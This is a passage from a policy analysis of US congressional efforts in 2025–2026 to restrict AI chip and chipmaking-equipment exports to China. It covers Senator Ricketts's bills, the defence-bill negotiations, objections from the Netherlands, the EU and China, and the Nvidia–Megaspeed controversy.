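The restrictions on servicing were among the harshest parts of the original bill. Engineers would have needed a licence to install, repair or even remotely update equipment at the listed factories, and officials would have had to refuse it. According to Faisal, negotiators have since softened this, so that ASML and others would need US permission but would not face an outright ban. This matters because Chinese factories already own many ASML machines, which need regular maintenance. A servicing ban would have reduced China's existing capacity, while a sales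 ban limits how fast it can add more. Under the softer version, the effect will depend on how freely the administration grants permission.

### The defence bill on 4 December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its version of MATCH on 22 April (AIP's bill tracker, 2026). In mid-July senators prepared to add MATCH, OVERWATCH and the Chip Security Act to their draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report that Banks's office reproduced. The House passed its own defence bill that month, leaving negotiators to combine the two.

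To address diversion, the Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, so officials could find out when a chip had gone missing. An amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House defence bill would start with a study of which tracking methods work reliably.

On Thursday 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three measures to the defence bill. He had not signalled support before, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, wrote on 4 December that Scott's was the last approval needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Negotiators had not yet released the compromise text, which Bloomberg expected within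 days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it. The measures could still be dropped before then, as congressional leaders dropped Banks's earlier GAIN AI Act from the previous year's defence bill.

SAFE is not one of the three, but it is similar to OVERWATCH. Both would insert a new section 1758A into the same export-control law, use the TPP limit of 4,800, and cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. However, OVERWATCH lacks SAFE's mandatory denial for everything above that limit. The reported package also has a provision against remote access, backed by Senator Dave McCormick.

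### Objections from Europe and China

The Dutch government objects to MATCH mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He said his main priority was to get the bill out of the NDAA, because it was much more likely to pass there. Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in publicising quarrels between Washington and its allies, but other outlets also report the Dutch opposition. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the aim was to stop MATCH from passing, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). By 5 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress, The Hague Insider reported in *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes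 fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

Supporters of the bill had addressed this argument in April, when Ricketts's office published their endorsements. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, called it prudent to work with allies before imposing controls on them. The bill describes a diplomatic agreement, with incentives for allies, as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". The deadline may well produce an agreement faster, but the Dutch would be negotiating under the threat that Washington will impose the controls if they refuse, which is what they object to.

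The European Union has taken the same side. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Several large member states support the Dutch, and Brussels is considering retaliation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that endorsed the bill, thinks waiting for agreement has failed. He argued that the United States has borne the costs of the controls while foreign suppliers "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment".

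ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20% of its revenue this year. It would probably lose less than that under MATCH, because the figure includes all its sales in China and the bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories there. Japan's Tokyo Electron also stands to lose sales. Ricketts answers that American toolmakers have already given up such business and that the present arrangement "puts American companies last". His complaint about competition is fair, but it gives the Dutch little reason to accept the loss unless they also share his view of the military danger.

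Dutch members of parliament warned in a letter to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). This could happen if ASML had less money for research, or if Chinese toolmakers gained a captive market at home. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, another supporter, replied in effect that continuing to sell is the danger. He said China has been exploiting gaps in the controls to buy "hundreds of billions of dollars' worth" of the American and allied tools it needs.

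The bill's definition of chokepoint equipment partly addresses the Dutch concern, because it is meant to exclude tools that China can already make well and in quantity. But the bill applies that test as of the day it becomes law, and it lists immersion machines regardless of the result. If Chinese companies learned to build good immersion machines in 2030, the bill as introduced would not automatically take ASML's off the list, and ASML would be shut out of a market that its Chinese rivals could supply.

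China opposes all of these measures. In July its Washington embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains, which it said companies and markets had built (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Regulations that China issued in April allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. ASML could therefore face penalties from Washington for servicing a Chinese factory and from Beijing for refusing to. Ricketts calls chipmaking equipment "an important dual-use technology", and his office says the equipment supports China's military modernisation. When he argued for the bill in April, he did not address the cost of Chinese retaliation, much of which would fall on Dutch and Japanese companies.

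## Where other Republicans and Democrats agree and disagree with him

Many members of Congress agree with Ricketts on chip exports to China. His main opponents are Nvidia and the administration of Donald Trump, a fellow Republican. He differs from his Democratic allies mostly over how to treat Trump, and some of them also want to slow AI development in the United States.

### Selling older chips to China

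Hardly anyone in Washington openly argues for selling China the best American chips. Trump ruled it out in a CBS interview, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). The dispute is over older chips, especially the H200.

Nvidia's case for selling chips to China starts with its software platform, CUDA. Most AI developers write programs for it, and moving that work to Huawei's chips takes time and money. As long as Chinese developers can buy American chips, they have less reason to move, and Huawei gets less revenue and less help fixing its software. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has often said that keeping those developers on American chips is key to US success, as Nellis reported for Reuters in November 2025. "America wins by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide," Huang wrote at the time. Nvidia also says that sales support American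 jobs and that the government vets the buyers, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

On this view, a ban does lasting damage because it gives Huawei a protected market. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* says that China has pushed faster for self-sufficiency since the American controls of 2022, and that Huawei's latest chips already power major training systems there. If so, Chinese hardware can train models as well as run them, and Ricketts's description of it is even more out of date.

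Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican who cosponsors the SAFE Chips Act, doubts that selling chips to China would slow it down. He expects Beijing to do everything it can to build its own chip industry whatever Washington sells, so exports would only speed up its progress in AI (Mediaite's *‘I’m Concerned’: Republican Senator Breaks With Trump Sending NVIDIA Chips to China*). His view mostly fits the history, since China's government was spending heavily on chipmaking years before 2022, and Beijing held back imports of the H200 for months after Washington approved it. Nvidia's argument holds only if Chinese companies can choose American chips freely, which their government has not allowed.

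Matt Pottinger, a senior White House adviser on Asia in Trump's first term, told a congressional hearing that H200s would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", from nuclear weapons to drones, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

Licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department approved about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million. If every approved chip were as powerful as an H200, together they would equal more than 40% of the roughly two million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. That is an upper bound, because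 some were probably weaker models and many had to stay outside mainland China.

Four approved buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The department added some approved buyers only after Commerce had cleared their licences. Being listed doesn't prove that a company passes its chips to the army, and Nvidia says the Chinese military has not bought its products. But the listings are awkward for an administration that tells Congress it vets buyers.

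Far fewer chips had arrived than Commerce approved. H200 sales in China were less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). So by then the sales had done little to arm China or keep it dependent. Nvidia has since stopped shipping, but Huang still defends such sales in principle. When Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, pressed him at the Senate hearing on 3 December, he said American companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government allowed it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable", Mollman and Feldman reported.

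Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, also objects that chips sent to China are chips that American customers can't buy. When Trump cleared H200 sales, she said he had given Nvidia "a green light to prioritize China" over startups and universities (Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on President Trump’s Clearing the Sale*). To address this, she and Jim Banks backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China.

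Nvidia replied that it never deprives American customers to serve anyone else, and lobbied hard against the bill, which the White House also opposed. The Senate had passed it in October 2025 as part of its version of the NDAA, but congressional leaders left it out of the final text that December. The measures now in the defence bill could be dropped in the same way, though they have also passed several stages with support from both parties.

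### Ricketts and the H200 decision

Ricketts has consistently presented his position as support for Trump. In November 2025, after Trump met Xi Jinping and made no concession on Blackwell chips, Ricketts, Banks, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and five other Republican senators wrote to the president applauding his "foresight and wisdom". Nellis reported that China hawks had feared a concession because Trump had said beforehand that the chips would be part of the talks.

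A month later Ricketts described the SAFE Chips Act in the same way, saying in his office's announcement that it would write "President Trump's current AI chip limitations" into law. In the same announcement, Cotton said it would "codify current administration policy". A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post instead described the bill as blocking the administration from loosening the rules for two and a half years.

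Both descriptions were accurate on 4 December 2025. The first stopped being true on 8 December, when Trump approved exports of the H200 chip to China. Ricketts had introduced the bill to preserve Trump's policy, but the same text would now reverse it.

Ricketts does not appear to have commented publicly on the approval. He kept his name on the SAFE Chips Act, and in April 2026 he cosponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would still allow H200 licences. Other Republicans were nearly as careful. According to BusinessWorld, Michael McCaul, a Texas congressman, said, "You cannot sell military-grade AI technology to China," but did not mention the H200. McCormick went a little further, saying he was concerned.

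Democrats blamed Trump by name. Eight senators wrote that his administration "clearly doesn't grasp the urgency of this contest", in a statement from the Office of Senator Reed. Another group of Democrats pointed out in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) that the approval came hours after the Justice Department had announced a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips into China. In May, Chris Coons, Ricketts's partner on the SAFE Chips Act, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why Lutnick had testified that Beijing was not allowing the sales, when Huang had said in March that both governments had approved them (Office of Senator Coons, 2026).

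There is a decent tactical case for Ricketts's approach. A bill needs Republican votes and the president's signature, and Trump is more likely to sign something that its sponsor calls his own policy. That description also has some basis in what the administration says. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for denying advanced compute to adversaries and pressing allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, which is close to what the MATCH Act would do. Feith, who supports those aims, told the Senate that they "haven't yet been realized". But Ricketts's approach leaves the public criticism to Democrats, and Trump has less reason to change course if he hears only praise from his own side.

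### Congress or the president

Trump treats chip controls as something he can bargain with. In July 2025 Lutnick said that letting Nvidia sell the H20 again was part of a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. A president can make such trades if Congress leaves the controls to him. He can also respond quickly when a company designs a chip to stay under a limit, as Nvidia did with the H20, whereas Congress might take years to amend a statute.

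Warren objects to this bargaining. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, she said Congress should set export policy by law, and that "tech billionaires like Nvidia's Jensen Huang" had no place in talks with China. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, accused Trump of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". A White House spokesman answered that Trump had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", and that Democrats had done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technology go abroad. Roll Call, which reported the exchange, noted that the Biden administration had indeed allowed Nvidia to sell some chips in China.

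Ricketts agrees with Warren and Schumer on the remedy, and Schumer was among the senators who introduced the MATCH Act with him. Republicans who want Congress involved have proposed different levels of involvement. In November 2025, Cotton and Coons backed a resolution that only stated the Senate's support for restricting chips. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted Congress to review chip exports much as it reviews arms sales, and introduced the first version of OVERWATCH days after the H200 approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Ricketts's SAFE Chips Act takes the decision away from the executive altogether for 30 months.

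The administration's reversals on the H20 and H200 are a reason to set some limit in law, because companies and allies can't plan around them and an adversary learns from them that controls are for sale. But a fixed number is also a problem, because nobody knows which chips will matter in 2029, when officials could first change the limits under Ricketts's bill.

Industry groups object to both the limits and the tracking. In September 2026, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, led a group that wrote to congressional leaders opposing Cotton's Chip Security Act. The group argued that "merely creating the impression" of more government control would make foreign buyers distrust American products. Anthropic did not join the lobbying. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a similar bill by 42 votes to 0 in March, despite such arguments.

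Supporters answer that the controls have worked under presidents of both parties. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) credits the first Trump administration with denying China the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and the Biden administration with extending the controls to the chips themselves. The coalition warns that smuggling, cloud access and weak controls in allied countries could erase the resulting U.S. lead.

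### The AI Diffusion Rule and sales to friendly countries

In April 2025 Ricketts led a letter to Lutnick opposing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and was the most ambitious chip control any administration has written. Tommy Tuberville of Alabama and five other Republicans signed the letter. Tuberville's office published the text in *Tuberville, Ricketts Fight for American Technology Dominance*.

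The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy American chips fairly freely if they met security conditions. Most of the world, including Israel, fell into a second tier with limits on how much each country could buy. China and other adversaries were in the third, and the senators did not object to that. They called the limits on the second tier "arbitrary" and predicted that buyers in those countries would turn to China's "unregulated, cheap substitutes", or that companies there would build their own AI industry outside American controls.

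This fits Ricketts's view that the country whose technology spreads furthest will win. On that view, refusing to sell to China weakens a rival, but extending the refusal to Israel or India hurts the American side. He welcomed the plan to rescind the rule, saying a replacement should promote "partnership with our friends and allies" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts Statement on Trump Administration’s Plan to Rescind Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025)).

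The threat of Chinese substitutes was weaker than the senators suggested, at least in the short run, because Huawei could not make enough chips for China, let alone for the whole second tier. The worldwide licence also let officials see where chips were going before they reached a country where someone might smuggle them out or rent them to a Chinese company, a purpose the letter barely discussed.

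Disagreement over the Diffusion Rule did not follow party lines. Warren and Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wanted to keep part of it. They asked for a replacement that would encourage companies to keep most of the computing infrastructure used to train frontier models in the United States, and that would impose "robust security guardrails on overseas data centers".

In July 2026 Warren said that dropping the rule without a replacement had opened another gap, this time in the controls on chip manufacturers. Huawei had once used a shell company to order what may have been millions of chips from TSMC. To prevent a repeat, the Biden administration told manufacturers to presume that any advanced chip needed a licence unless they had checked the customer. Warren argued in *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that this safeguard worked only alongside the worldwide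 licence requirement, which the Trump administration had stopped enforcing.

Both policy and Ricketts have moved somewhat closer to Warren's position. The November 2026 rule requires licences for five friendly countries. OVERWATCH's condition that trusted companies keep half of their computing capacity at home is close to what Warren and Rounds had asked for.

### AI rules at home

Agreement on China is a poor guide to what a senator wants done with AI in the United States. The clearest test so far was over preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In 2025 Republicans proposed a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, using federal broadband money as leverage. On 1 July the Senate, including Ricketts, voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

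That vote is weak evidence of a senator's views on AI regulation. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it once its defeat was certain. A senator could vote that way because he wanted states to regulate AI, or because he wanted a national standard but disliked this version.

Ricketts has supported at least one domestic AI rule. In 2023 he introduced a bill to require watermarks on AI-generated content, which lapsed with that Congress. The bill dealt with deepfakes and deception, not the dangers of very capable models. In his export letters, he came closest to addressing those dangers in mid-2025, when he proposed controls on frontier training technology to keep it from adversaries. In his statement on the SAFE Chips Act, he likewise treated powerful AI as dangerous in Chinese hands, but did not discuss whether it might also be dangerous in American hands through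 accident, misuse or loss of control.

Warren supports chip controls and also wants limits on AI development at home. "We need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence," she said at the December hearing, and promised to fight for it in the next Congress (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She added that, whatever people thought of regulation, she had not met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to have American AI. As the committee's senior Democrat, she is in line to chair it in January and could pursue both goals there.

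Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, goes much further. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Ricketts, by contrast, wants American companies to widen their lead over China as fast as they can, and a pause would let China narrow it.

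Yet chip controls could make a pause easier to defend. With less compute, China would need longer to catch up, so the United States could spend more time on safety without falling behind. A lawmaker who fears superintelligence more than they fear China could therefore vote for Ricketts's bills for very different reasons from his.

### What the Nvidia and Megaspeed affair changed

In November 2026 a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became part of the argument about chips. It matters for export policy because it involves Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore that investigators suspect of smuggling. US officials suspect that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with whom Jensen Huang reportedly had an undisclosed relationship, worked with Chinese intelligence. Reuters could not confirm any links between her and Chinese spy services (*US Justice Dept did not open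 probe into Huang before reinstatement*, 2026), and China has called the claims smears.

The handling of the smuggling case also raised questions about the Commerce Department. Its agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's general counsel emailed them in August 2025 to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission to contact them. The agents refused a meeting. A Commerce official said Kessler told them to keep handling the case by the book, but some officials thought the contact could taint the investigation. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work and is now running a criminal inquiry into Megaspeed. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), the source for this account, is based on reporting by *The New York Times*.

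Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance told it that the Justice Department saw no security risk. Both Republicans and Democrats were angry. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, said Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls and that the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). The chip measures were in the Senate's draft defence bill by then, but Tim Scott did not approve them until 3 December, the day he told Huang's hearing that the door to China "must be slammed shut".

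Huang said at that hearing he believed diversion happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers. He denied selling restricted chips to any customer that Nvidia believed was diverting them. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips, though Huang conceded that not every customer or country would accept it. Andy Kim, Ricketts's partner on the MATCH Act, asked about companies that rent out computing power to users who might be linked to China's military. Huang said it was hard to know, "because obviously they're not my customers".

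When Ricketts pressed Huang about misleading the board, Huang said that he "did not volunteer" his affairs and that the directors had not asked about them until recently. The subpoenas Ricketts wants might show whether Nvidia's directors took the security risk seriously, but Kim's questions were more directly relevant to how chips and computing power reach China.

A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Reuters reported that the department had not opened an investigation of Huang, so the statement carries less weight than a formal clearance would. Attorney General Todd Blanche relied on continuing inquiries into two Nvidia customers, Megaspeed and Super Micro Computer. Nvidia had cooperated with those inquiries and was not a target. On 6 December Blanche told ABC News (*Blanche*,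 2026) that the department "absolutely" had no evidence of a crime, but that it would charge anyone at Nvidia, including Huang, if it found such evidence (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*).

If Nvidia obeyed the law and its chips still reached China in large numbers, the law is not working, which is an argument for tracking chips and checking who rents them. It is a weaker argument for the SAFE Chips Act, which would stop lawful sales, because the chips Huang admitted were reaching China had gone there unlawfully.

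The Banking Committee has also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, whose department issues the licences, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
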